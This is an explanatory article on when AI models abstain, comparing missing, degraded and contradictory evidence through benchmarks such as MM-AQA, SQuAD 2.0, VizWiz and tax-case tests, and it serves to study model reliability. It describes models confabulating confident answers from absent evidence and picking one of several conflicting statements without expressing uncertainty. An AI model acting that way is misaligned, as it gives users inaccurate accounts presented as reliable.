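# Why AI models decline to answer when evidence is missing but answer when it is damaged or contradictory

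## Abstention and the ways evidence can fail

Abstention, in research on AI systems, means declining to answer a question because the evidence does not settle it. This differs from refusing a harmful request, which the model could answer but declines for other reasons. Some papers use one word for both, including the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Much recent work on abstention concerns vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and produce text. People use them to read charts, scanned contracts and medical images, which often arrive incomplete or damaged. The models often decline to answer when evidence is missing but usually answer when it contradicts itself.

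Suppose someone gives a model a company's annual report and asks for third-quarter sales. In the intact report, a table on page 12 lists them as $4.2 million. Three other copies of the report are faulty.

In one copy, page 12 is missing. A model can abstain by replying that the pages it received do not include quarterly sales. If it answers instead, it must get the number some other way, perhaps by extending the trend of the other quarters or making up a plausible figure. A confident answer based on details not in the evidence is called a confabulation.

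In another copy, page 12 is present but badly out of focus. The table's outline is visible, but the blurred figure in the third-quarter column could be 4.2 or 4.7. A model that abstains reports that the figure is illegible. The alternative is reconciliation, which means giving one answer from faulty evidence, either by choosing one reading of the blurred figure or by filling in the number from context.

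In the last copy, the table on page 12 is legible and puts third-quarter sales at $4.2 million, but a note at the end of the report puts them at $3.6 million. A model that abstains replies that the two figures conflict and that the report gives no way to tell which is correct. A model that reconciles might choose either figure or blend them into "about $3.9 million". It could also give a flagged answer, which commits to one figure and mentions the conflict, such as "Sales were $4.2 million according to the table, though a note gives $3.6 million." Many tests have no separate category for flagged answers.

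Evidence is *absent* when the information needed for the answer was never there or someone has removed it. It is *degraded* when the source is present but blurred, darkened, cropped, noisy or corrupted. It is *contradictory* when two sources, or two parts of one source, support incompatible answers. A question is *unanswerable* when the evidence supports no single answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026), which presents the MM-AQA benchmark of hidden pages, blurred figures and planted notes, counts a question as unanswerable if several competing answers are equally defensible. Competing answers may not be equally defensible, however. If a table from audited accounts contradicts an unsigned note, many readers would say that the question has an answer.

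### Where the borders blur

A slightly blurred page is still readable, but with enough blur the figure on it disappears, and the reader learns no more than if the page were missing. Similarly, a completely black image is technically degraded but provides no evidence.

Researchers distinguish missing from damaged evidence in different ways. Madhusudhan and colleagues classify a heavily blurred chart as "evidence removal", along with hidden pages. Elsewhere in the same benchmark, they divide every pixel value by 15, which leaves the image nearly black, and classify the result as "occlusion ambiguity". *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) had annotators put all-black photographs in the same class as blurry ones. A result for "degraded" evidence in one paper may therefore concern images that other researchers would classify as missing evidence.

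How evidence is missing also affects whether models answer, even when the same information is lost. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested models that answer questions about video, using questions that could be answered from the original clip. When ten seconds of black replaced the clip, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73.0% of the questions. When it received no video at all, under the same instruction to answer from the video, it declined only 2.3%. The first figure comes from a subset of 200 questions and the second from all 661, but the difference between the rates is far too large for that to explain. Neither input contained any information about the scene, so a model does not always abstain when evidence is absent.

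Evidence can also be partly missing. In one of Zhang and colleagues' clips, only the neck of a musical instrument is visible, but the strings under the player's fingers narrow it to a guitar, a bass or a ukulele. The researchers label such questions "guessable" and count a hedged guess as correct. A test with only two labels would class the question as unanswerable and reward a model for declining to answer.

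Degraded and contradictory evidence also overlap, because whether an altered figure creates a contradiction depends on the rest of the document. If someone changes a 4 to a 7 in the sales table and the figure appears nowhere else, no reader could notice. If the chairman's letter on page 2 repeats the original figure, the same change creates a contradiction that a reader can detect.

### Scoring abstention

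The number of times a model abstains does not show whether it abstains on the right questions. Suppose a tester takes 50 questions that a set of documents answers, then makes a second version of each by removing, blurring or contradicting the evidence. That gives 100 questions, half of them unanswerable. The invented numbers below compare an ordinary model with two systems whose behavior does not depend on the state of the evidence.

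| | Ordinary model | Always abstains | Never abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answerable: correct | 35 | 0 | 38 |
| 50 answerable: wrong | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| 50 answerable: abstained | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 unanswerable: abstained | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 unanswerable: answered | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| **Accuracy on answerable questions** | 70% | 0% | 76% |
| **False abstention** | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| **Abstention recall** | 40% | 100% | 0% |
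| **Pooled score** | 55% | 50% | 38% |
| **Both twins right** | 30% | 0% | 0% |

*Accuracy on answerable questions* is the share of the 50 intact questions that the model gets right (35 out of 50). *False abstention* is the share of those questions that it declines to answer (5 out of 50). *Abstention recall*, which some papers call unanswerable accuracy, is the share of the unanswerable questions on which it abstains (20 out of 50). Published recall figures need some care because the formula in Wen and colleagues also counts every wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention, which would lower the ordinary model's recall from 40% to 33% (20 out of 60).

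The pooled score, which adds correct answers to correct abstentions, is a poor measure of performance. The ordinary model scores five points higher than a system that always abstains without using the question. That system would have scored 90% if the tester had made 90 of the 100 questions unanswerable.

A fairer measure scores the questions in pairs. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built a test in which the model must withhold an answer when a visual question has no solution. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on steering vision-language models towards abstention, describes the test's paired measure, "dual accuracy", which gives the model credit only if it answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on the unsolvable twin. A system that always abstains and one that never does both score zero, whatever the mix of questions, because each gets at least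 one question in every pair wrong. The ordinary model gets 15 of 50 pairs right. It abstained on 20 faulty twins, but on five of those it had also abstained on the intact version, which suggests that the damage had little to do with those five abstentions.

Dual accuracy doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer does. Wen and colleagues also list "effective reliability", which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions. On that measure the ordinary model scores (35 − 10 − 30)/100, or −5%, while a model that never answers scores zero. If a wrong sales figure hurts the user as much as a right one helps, the user would be better off without this model.

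All of these measures require a definition of abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of 20 language models, counts any response that refrains from a direct answer, including one that gives caveats or remarks on the unanswerable part of a question. Madhusudhan and colleagues search the response for set phrases such as "I don't know". A flagged answer about the sales figure could count as an abstention under the first definition but would probably count as a plain answer under the second.

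### Where the idea came from

The option to decline is much older than language models. Chow, an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, wanted machines to read characters corrupted by poor printing, so research on declining began with degraded evidence. Chow's paper, *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), aimed to minimize expected loss. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) restates the resulting rule that a system should predict the most probable class only when confidence in it is high enough, and otherwise reject the input.

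Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and an abstention carries a penalty *d* between 0 and 1. If the best available answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, which is lower than the penalty for abstaining when *p* is greater than 1 − *d*. With *d* at 0.2, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. In the sales example, a reader who finds the table and the note equally credible has *p* = 0.5 and should abstain, while a reader who trusts the table at nine to one has *p* = 0.9 and should answer.

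This became the field of selective prediction, which studies classifiers that can decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern image recognition. In its system, a function *f* classifies the image and a function *g* decides whether to release the result. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the system answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those inputs. Raising the threshold for *g* usually lowers both. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the system answered almost 60% of the images. For those, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be among the system's five best guesses at least 98% of the time.

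In that setting every image has a correct label, and the system abstains because it might choose the wrong one. Research on reading comprehension also had to deal with questions that the given text does not answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing set about Wikipedia paragraphs. Paid writers had to make each question relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer. For example, one question is what a 1937 treaty on whaling was called. Its paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then offers a wrong answer by naming the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

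The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested on SQuAD 2.0 scored 66.3 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 89.5 for people. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, the percentage of test questions without an answer. Roughly half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both people and systems, exactly matched the plausible phrase that the question writers had picked out. Plausible phrases in the text therefore prompted answers even when the evidence was only missing.

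Declining a question because it has no answer is a different skill from declining it because it is too hard. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen et al., 2025) distinguishes problems that contain a contradiction from problems that exceed the model's ability, and reports that language models often conflate the two.

VizWiz, the counterpart of SQuAD 2.0 for photographs, appeared the same year. Blind people photographed something with a phone and recorded a spoken question about it, such as which pills these were or when a carton expired. Gurari and colleagues collected ten answers to each of about 31,000 questions. Annotators could reply "unsuitable image" if the photograph was too poor to use, or "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half the annotators chose one of these replies. The flaws in the photographs occurred naturally,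 because the photographers could not check for blur, darkness or a finger over the lens.

SQuAD 2.0 covers absent evidence, and VizWiz covers both absent and degraded evidence. Contradictory evidence has had less attention. AbstentionBench sorts 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, into six scenarios, such as false premises and outdated information, but none is a conflict between two supplied sources.

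### The puzzle

In April 2026, Madhusudhan and colleagues tested the different kinds of failure in one benchmark and found that models tend to abstain when image or text evidence is missing, but try to reconcile the evidence when it is degraded or contradictory. This is odd because a contradiction is in one respect the easiest defect to point to. Both conflicting figures are legible on the page, whereas a missing page can only be inferred from a gap.

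There are four competing explanations for this pattern. The first is that models are miscalibrated. A model's confidence in an answer does not match how often it is right, so it states a contested figure as confidently as an undisputed one. The second is that models are limited in their reasoning. To find a contradiction, a model has to locate both passages and compare them, and it may settle on an answer before it gets that far. The third is that training has rewarded answers far more than admissions of ignorance, so models answer whenever they have material to build an answer from. The fourth is that answering is not always a mistake, because real documents are full of errors, and someone who finds that a table and a stray note disagree can often tell which to believe.

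## The experiment that found the pattern

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste built MM-AQA by taking questions that had answers and damaging either the evidence or the question. Unlike the flaws in VizWiz's photographs, this damage was deliberate, so the researchers knew what they had done to each item and could compare one kind of damage with another. MM-AQA has 2,079 questions, 1,137 intact and 942 unanswerable.

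The questions come from two older collections. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 college-level problems that combine text with images such as diagrams and charts. MM-AQA uses 30 problems from each of ten science and engineering subjects. *MMLongBench-Doc* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,082 questions about 135 PDF documents, such as financial reports and academic papers, averaging 47.5 pages. Of these questions, 223 had no answer in the document. For each of the others, Ma and colleagues recorded the "evidence pages", the pages a reader needs to answer it. They also dropped 94 questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered correctly without seeing the document. A model that answers one of the remaining questions after the evidence has been removed is therefore probably guessing.

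In MM-AQA, the models receive only the question and the evidence pages, so they don't have to search a 47-page report to discover that something is wrong with it.

### Twenty-two ways to break a question

Thirteen of the 22 operations apply to MMMU problems. Three remove part of the image. A program cuts off half of it from one side, covers at least 70% of it with scattered black rectangles, or lays a gray film over it and masks the labels. In one biology problem, the question still asks for the structure numbered 170 in a cross-section of the leg, but black rectangles hide key parts of the drawing. Another three operations keep the image's outline but make the image hard to read with black bars, near-total darkness or heavy blur.

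The other seven change only the question. Four make it ask for something the image cannot show, such as an object that isn't there or a measurement too fine to take. Three make the question ambiguous or inconsistent. For example, one engineering problem asks how much load a concrete foundation can bear. The rewritten version allows two ways of drawing the perimeter used in the calculation, which give different answers.

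The program has nine operations for documents. Three remove evidence by hiding half of the evidence pages and cutting the rest at the midpoint, covering central parts of the pages with black rectangles, or blurring the relevant chart. Three corrupt evidence by erasing numbers, changing them, or merging table columns under one unclear heading. One creates a contradiction by adding a note that conflicts with the evidence. Of the last two, one inserts false rows into a table, and the other moves the question outside the period the document covers, for instance by changing the year in a question about Netflix's operating leases from 2015 to 2031.

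Blurred charts are in an unexpected group, and so are tables with their numbers erased, which count as corrupted. This matters because the main finding depends on the contrast between the groups.

### One question from source to test

One published example is about a paper on DETR, a system that detects objects in images. The original question is what color the "multi-head self-attention layer" is in Figure 10, a diagram of the system, and anyone who can see the figure can answer it.

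Keyword rules first sort each document question into one of seven types, such as counting, comparison or visual, which includes questions about what a figure shows. The contradiction operation is used mainly on visual and descriptive questions. A program then scores how well each operation suits the question. An operation that makes no sense for the question, such as shifting the date when there is no date, loses 95% of its score. Among the operations that score well enough, the program gives priority to the category it has used least, which keeps the categories from becoming too uneven.

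For the DETR question, a language model wrote a note claiming that in a later revision of the document the layer is gray because of print constraints. The program attached the note to the end of the question and left the figure as it was. (In a few contradiction items the note alone did not work well, and the researchers also blurred the image slightly.)

The damaged item then has to pass several checks. A vision-language model tries to answer it, and the pipeline rejects the item if the model has more than low confidence in its answer. Two vision-language models then judge the item independently without seeing the original. If both call it unanswerable, it enters the benchmark. If both call it answerable, the program tries again, up to five times. If they disagree, a person decides. The researchers discarded 12% of the MMMU items and 17% of the document items. Corrupted documents failed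 most often, at 22%, because readers could often still work out the answer from context after a small change to a number. After early trials, the researchers settled on changes of 20% to 50%.

Finally, three annotators examined a sample of 400 items. They treated a question as unanswerable if no one could reliably determine the right answer from the supplied evidence alone. They confirmed 98% of the items that the models had accepted as unanswerable.

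A contradiction in this benchmark, as in the DETR example, is a conflicting claim in the question, while the document remains consistent. It is as if the person asking about third-quarter sales had added that a later edition of the report gives a different figure. The DETR question is still about what Figure 10 shows, so readers can dispute whether the model should decline to answer.

### How often the models abstained

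Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5-32B-VL. Each model answered under an ordinary prompt and under one that penalizes errors. The table gives their abstention recall.

| | MMMU, ordinary prompt | MMMU, error-penalizing prompt | Documents, ordinary prompt | Documents, error-penalizing prompt |
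|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.5% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 37.9% |

The ordinary prompt instructs the model to answer carefully and to reply directly if it clearly can. It requires an explanation followed by a final answer, and it does not mention the option of declining. Under this prompt, all three models answered almost everything, though Sonnet was a partial exception on documents.

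Sonnet abstained on about 117 of the 689 unanswerable document questions. Even if all of those abstentions were on the 354 items with removed evidence, Sonnet would still have answered two-thirds of those items. By the same calculation, GPT-5 would have answered at least 96%. So the main finding, that models abstain when evidence is missing, holds only when something in the prompt pushes them to abstain.

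The error-penalizing prompt warns that wrong answers will have extreme consequences, and that the user will go to prison and pay a fine if the model makes mistakes. It then tells the model to answer only if it is very confident, and otherwise to say "I Don't Know". In terms of Chow's rule, the threat raises the penalty for an error relative to the penalty for abstaining, so a model that weighs the two should require more confidence before it answers.

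The prompt also tells the model that it may decline and supplies the wording. The researchers detect abstentions by searching for set phrases, so that wording could account for some of the increase. Under the ordinary prompt, a model might write that the figure is illegible and then offer a best guess, and the search could miss that response. Kirichenko and colleagues avoid some of this problem by having a language model judge each response.

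An earlier text-only test helps separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the permission. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduced the same kind of prompt for multiple-choice questions. The researchers made a question unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a plausible wrong one. Every question included the option "I Don't Know/None of the Above", whatever the prompt, so the models always had permission to decline and the words to do it.

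On questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, the threatening prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstention recall from 32.8% to 62.2% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 48.0% to 38.4%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall rose only from 0.6% to 7.1%. Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, abstained more under a milder warning (65.1%) than under the threat (54.2%). Pressure itself can therefore change how often a model abstains, but a stronger threat doesn't reliably produce more abstention.

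A prompt that made models abstain indiscriminately would also raise recall, so the results on answerable questions matter too. On documents, Sonnet's accuracy on these questions fell only from 67.3% to 64.6%, and GPT-5's from 62.9% to 61.2%, while Qwen's rose slightly, from 58.2% to 59.8%. False abstention, calculated from the published abstention rates, rose from about 2% to 9% for Sonnet and from about 1% to 7% for the other two. For each model, more than 80% of the additional abstentions were on unanswerable questions.

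Accuracy fell less than false abstention rose, which suggests that many false abstentions replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. For a user who wants reliable figures from a document, the threatening prompt did more good than harm.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste conclude that the models have signals of uncertainty that they suppress by default. The new abstentions were concentrated on damaged items, which shows that the models can tell many of them from intact ones. But a warning about errors might also lead a model to examine the page more carefully, so the result doesn't show that the models had already made this distinction under the ordinary prompt.

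### Which kinds of damage led to abstention

The comparison between kinds of damage used only Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the error-penalizing prompt and an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers chose this setup because it balanced accuracy and abstention well. The ordinary prompt would have produced few abstentions to compare. With Sonnet, adding a second model to check the answers produced abstentions on up to 95% of the unanswerable document questions, which left little room for differences between kinds of damage.

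| Kind of damage | Items | Abstention recall | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | | | |
| Evidence removed | 354 | 86.4% | 1.8 |
| Evidence corrupted | 196 | 71.4% | 3.2 |
| Question out of range | 54 | 64.8% | 6.5 |
| Contradictory note | 85 | 37.6% | 5.3 |
| **MMMU problems** | | | |
| Broken question | 65 | 78.5% | 5.1 |
| Ambiguous question | 48 | 45.8% | 7.2 |
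| Occluded image | 60 | 43.3% | 6.4 |
| Missing visual information | 80 | 26.2% | 4.9 |

Percentages from the two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because Sonnet abstained on 74.5% of all unanswerable document questions in this setup but on 47.4% of the MMMU ones. A hard document category can therefore have a higher percentage than an easy MMMU category.

Sonnet abstained on 32 of the 85 items with a contradictory note, compared with about 306 of the 354 with removed evidence, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. The result also held under a different method, in which Sonnet rated its confidence from 1 to 5 under the ordinary prompt and the researchers counted any answer rated 4 or lower as an abstention. Contradictory notes again had the lowest recall, at 34.1%.

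The researchers describe Sonnet's behavior on the other 53 items as reconciliation, but the score only records that the model did not abstain. In the DETR example, a model could give the color in the figure, accept the note's claim that the layer is gray, or give one color and point out the conflict. All three would count as the same failure, even though a reader who trusts figures over stray notes would call the first response correct, and many users would prefer the third to "I Don't Know".

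MMMU provides little evidence that models find contradictions especially difficult. One of the three operations in its ambiguity category adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, and the category's overall result is close to the MMMU average. However, the category has only 48 items and mixes contradictions with other kinds of ambiguity, so it is weak evidence either way.

The claim about degraded evidence has much weaker support. Sonnet abstained on 71.4% of the corrupted documents, 15 points less often than when evidence was removed but 34 points more often than when it was contradictory. At that rate, the model was not generally reconciling the evidence. On MMMU, abstention on occluded images was only four points below the average.

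The grouping of operations makes the contrast look cleaner than it is. Under the confidence method, Sonnet's highest recall on documents was for blurred figures, at 96.4%. A blurred figure is degraded evidence, but MM-AQA counts it as removed, so it contributes to the high score for removal. (The 96.4% does not mean that Sonnet declined to answer those questions. It means that Sonnet gave them less than the maximum confidence.)

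The corruption category includes tables with the numbers erased, so the information is missing. When the program changes numbers instead of erasing them, it also deletes random words. These gaps make the damage visible, which a single changed figure would not. This may explain why Sonnet abstained so often on corruption.

The MMMU results contradict the broad claim that models abstain when image evidence is absent. Of the four categories, "missing visual information" produced the least abstention. Sonnet answered about three-quarters of these problems, even though the program had cut away half of the image, covered most of it in black, or masked its labels.

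### The proposed explanation

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste attribute the ordering to what they call *structural explicitness*. A defect is structurally explicit if the model can recognize that the evidence is insufficient without trying to work out an answer. It is inexplicit if the input looks complete or seems to hold enough for a partial recovery. They propose that when a defect is inexplicit, the model starts building an answer from whatever is there and commits to it before the defect becomes apparent.

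The principle fits the extremes in the document results. A hidden page leaves an obvious gap, while a contradictory note leaves the original evidence intact, so the model still has everything it would normally use to answer. The cases differ in how obvious the defect is in the input, whatever the mix of images and text.

It also fits the broken questions in MMMU. In one of the original problems, the top of a 25-foot ladder slides down a wall at 1 foot per second, and the question is how fast the bottom is moving when the bottom is 7 feet from the wall. The top is then 24 feet up, so the bottom moves at 24/7, or about 3.4, feet per second. In the rewritten version, the ladder grows longer as it slides, and the question refers to a second image that the problem doesn't include. A reader could reject the question because of the missing image alone, without doing any mechanics.

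The rewritten question in the ladder example is more than twice as long as the original, despite a stated limit of 120%, and it reads as if a language model wrote it. The intact questions keep their original wording, so Sonnet might abstain partly because a question looks odd. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test questions that a language model had rewritten in the same style but left answerable.

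The masked images are harder to explain. Black rectangles covering 70% of a diagram are very obvious damage, yet these images belong to the category with the least abstention. The researchers say the model infers the missing parts because the question is still coherent and some of the image is visible. But both conditions also hold for images under black bars, which belong to a category with more abstention. The researchers attribute the abstention in that category to extreme darkness and heavy blur being clear warnings, and it is unclear why black rectangles would not be a clear warning too.

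The document results make this more puzzling. In that half of the benchmark, black rectangles over the evidence pages count as removal, the best-detected category, and Sonnet's recall on them under the confidence method was 85.6%. In the other half, similar damage falls in the worst-detected category.

Factors other than the visibility of the damage may contribute. MMMU problems, unlike the document questions, come with a short list of answer choices, which makes guessing easy. The problems have also been public since 2023, so a model might recall the original diagram or its answer from training. MM-AQA does not test either possibility. Removing the answer choices from the masked items would be an easy way to test the first.

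A question about the year 2031 creates a similar difficulty. The defect is plain from the question, but abstention on out-of-range questions was ten points below the document average. The researchers suggest that the model extrapolates a trend because the document looks complete. That may be true, but then a plain defect in the question counts as explicit in MMMU and as less explicit in a document. The same category also includes false table rows, which are much harder to spot, and the published figure does not separate the two.

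The weakness in all these cases is that nobody measured explicitness independently of the results. If people had rated how obvious each defect was before any model was tested on it, researchers could have used the ratings to predict which categories would be hard, then checked whether the prediction held. Without that test, structural explicitness is a plausible description of the ordering, with some awkward exceptions.

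### How much weight the figures can bear

The category results come only from Sonnet, so they don't show whether GPT-5 or Qwen has the same profile. There is reason to expect differences, because models from the same period can differ greatly on a single kind of defect, such as missing evidence. Ma and colleagues tested 2024 models on the 223 questions that the source documents never answered, giving each model the text that character-recognition software had extracted from the pages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 73.4% and GPT-4o scored 18.6%.

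Several categories are also small. The out-of-range category has 54 questions and a standard error of 6.5 points, so its true rate could easily be anywhere from the low fifties to the high seventies. That overlaps with the likely range for corrupted documents, so the order of those two categories is uncertain. The order of ambiguous questions and occluded images in MMMU is uncertain for the same reason. The gap between removal and contradiction is the safest comparison in the table.

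The checking procedure introduces a bias that is harder to quantify. The two models that judged whether an item was unanswerable come from the same families as the models under test. If models in a family tend to miss the same defects, the checkers will have wrongly rejected some unanswerable items as answerable. The benchmark would then contain too few of the defects that these models find hardest, and it would overstate their abstention recall. Human annotators examined some of the items that the checkers had judged answerable, and disagreed or found the case borderline about 4% of the time. The researchers discarded those items, which improved the quality of the remaining set but did not restore the missed defects.

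A contradictory item entered the benchmark only if both checking models called it unanswerable or a person settled their disagreement. Sonnet still answered most of these items when it received them as ordinary questions. Judging whether a question has an answer may be easier for a model than declining to answer it, although the checkers and Sonnet also had different instructions.

The researchers score performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a model's responses track the correct ones across answerable and unanswerable questions. It is 1 for perfect performance and about 0 for random abstention. The best system, Sonnet on its own, averages 0.344 across the two halves when each half uses its most favorable prompt. A human expert would score an estimated 0.83, though no one actually answered the MM-AQA questions.

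For that estimate, the researchers took published human scores on all of MMMU and used AI models' scores to scale them to its science subjects. This gave an accuracy between 72.9% and 84.8%, and they used the midpoint, 78.9%. For the document questions, they assumed 90% accuracy, based on human performance on other reading tests. They also assumed that an expert would never abstain on an answerable question and would abstain on 98.5% of the unanswerable ones.

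Varying the MMMU accuracy within its range moves the human estimate only between 0.79 and 0.87, so that assumption has little effect. The 98.5% figure is more questionable, and it stays fixed throughout. People answered about 10.5% of the adversarial questions in SQuAD 2.0 incorrectly. The researchers argue that most of MM-AQA's defects are easier to see, which is reasonable for a blacked-out page.

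The 98.5% assumes that careful people would almost always decline to answer when a note in the question contradicts a clear figure on the page, though whether they should is disputed. If they instead trusted the figure in all 85 of those items, their abstention recall on documents could not exceed 88%, and the benchmark would count those answers as errors.

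## Where the pattern recurs and where it breaks

In MM-AQA, the contradictory note comes with the question, so a model has some reason to ignore it and trust the document. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) puts both halves of the contradiction in the same source, where neither has more authority. It uses only text, so it also tests whether the pattern depends on images.

### Tax cases with missing or contradictory facts

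Sadowski and Chudziak started with 91 short cases from SARA, a collection of problems on US federal income tax. Each case describes a household and asks how much tax someone owes. In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and Bob had no income. They married that February and file separately, and Alice owes $6,621.

The researchers created missing facts by removing a number that the calculation needs. The reader of Alice's case then learns that she had income but not how much. To create a contradiction, they kept all the facts and added a sentence that conflicts with one of them, in this case that Alice and Bob file jointly. The final set had 78 cases with a missing number and 108 with a contradiction about marital status, filing status or dependents.

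Each model received the tax statute, the case and the question. It could return only a dollar amount or "null", and the prompt told it to return null if the facts did not determine the answer. GPT-5 mini returned the correct $6,621 for the original case and null when Alice's income was missing. When the facts stated that the couple filed both jointly and separately, it returned $6,621 again.

The table shows results for six models from 2025 and 2026, averaged over three runs. The last column comes from a separate test in which the same models checked the contradictory cases instead of solving them.

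| | Missing fact: abstained | Contradiction: abstained | Contradiction: gave original answer | Contradiction: flagged when checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

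All six models declined to answer more often when a fact was missing, so the pattern can occur without images. The gap is small for Qwen3.7-Plus, which answered $0 in almost half of the missing-fact cases.

The first four models solved 89% to 97% of the intact cases to within 10% of the right amount. GPT-5.2 solved only 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 18%, possibly because they had to give a number without first working through the arithmetic. These two models usually had no correct answer to repeat, so their low figures for original answers are not a sign of caution.

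When a fact was missing, no model gave the original answer more than 1.3% of the time, mostly because nobody can calculate $6,621 without knowing Alice's income, so the abstention rates are the fairer comparison.

Even that comparison has a flaw, because the missing facts are numbers and the contradictory ones are categories. Sadowski and Chudziak chose this pairing to make each defect clear, since a reader can often infer a missing filing status from context and might take a second income figure as an update. But real documents often contain conflicting figures, and the study doesn't show how the models would treat them.

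The answer format also prevented the models from giving an answer while pointing out the conflict. A human tax preparer might work out Alice's tax under both filing statuses and ask which applies. The models couldn't do this, so the format partly explains why they didn't mention the conflict.

In the checking test, each model received the same material but only had to report whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. GPT-5 mini now pointed out that Alice and Bob could not file both jointly and separately. The four accurate models flagged 75% to 83% of contradictions, and no model reported a contradiction in more than 5.5% of intact cases.

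Sadowski and Chudziak then combined the two tasks, replacing a model's answer with null whenever its own check found a contradiction. Abstention on contradictory cases rose to between 71% and 83% for all six models, while accuracy on intact cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. Solving the same case three times and looking for disagreement caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, but most of the models ran at a setting that keeps repeated answers nearly identical, which put this method at a disadvantage.

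The checks were unreliable at detecting missing facts, reporting one in 80% of the intact cases. They often cited details such as age or itemized deductions that a strict preparer might ask for. An instruction to check can therefore make a model treat sufficient information as incomplete, even though the model rarely reports contradictions that don't exist.

Detection also depended on how strict the contradiction was. The four accurate models flagged at least 95% of the conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of those over dependents. A household can have a child who does not legally count as a dependent, so the models may have been right not to flag some of those cases.

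### Conflicts in long documents and between media

Alice's case is only a few sentences long, so the conflicting statements are close together. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling (2025) adapted a standard test in which a model has to find one fact planted in a long document. They instead planted three mutually exclusive statements and varied their position, repetition, layout and relevance to the surrounding text.

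The models, including commercial systems, almost always picked one statement without expressing uncertainty. They favored statements that were repeated, came late in the document, or used certain wordings. Repetition can be a reason to believe a statement, but position usually isn't, unless the later text is a correction. In Alice's contradictory case, GPT-5 mini's answer also matched the later statement, though a single case can't show that the order mattered.

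Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tested conflicts between video, sound and text. They started with 255 questions, each paired with video, sound and text that all presented the same thing, such as a barking dog, and each requiring some general knowledge about it. They then replaced none, one, two or all three with material about something else. They applied all eight combinations to every question, using both real and AI-generated media, which gave 4,080 items. Every question had five answer choices, one of which was to abstain.

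The table gives the range of abstention rates across ten models from 2024 and 2025, without step-by-step prompting and with AI-generated media. It also shows how often human annotators judged abstention to be right.

| Sources replaced | Models abstained | Annotators abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4–8.2% | 0% |
| One | 2.5–18.2% | 0% |
| Two | 5.0–43.8% | 1.2% |
| All three | 14.9–81.4% | 97.6% |

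The annotators almost never abstained when two of the three sources had been replaced, although the sources would then usually show three different things. Their rule was to choose the listed answer with the most support. The intact source supported one listed answer, and the replacements presumably tended to support none. When all three sources were replacements, no listed answer had clear support, so the high abstention in the last row may reflect missing support as much as conflict.

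The models responded to conflict, but by the annotators' standard they abstained too often with two replacements and too rarely with three. Conflict affected their confidence less. Gemini 2.5's average confidence in its chosen answer fell only from 99.7% with no replacements to 98.5% with two, while its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%. With all three sources replaced, step-by-step prompting cut Gemini 2.0's abstention rate from 81% to 51% but raised a Qwen reasoning model's rate from 61% to 69%.

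The models relied mainly on text. Replacing the text alone lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for video and almost nothing for sound. People could identify the subject about equally well from each source, so text was not simply the easiest source to identify it from.

*When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) found a similar tendency to favor one medium. Its test, CMC-Bench, has 3,768 items, each of which gives a model a retrieved text and a retrieved image. Both sources, only the text, only the image, or neither may support the right answer. Disagreement between the sources lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points for the four open models tested.

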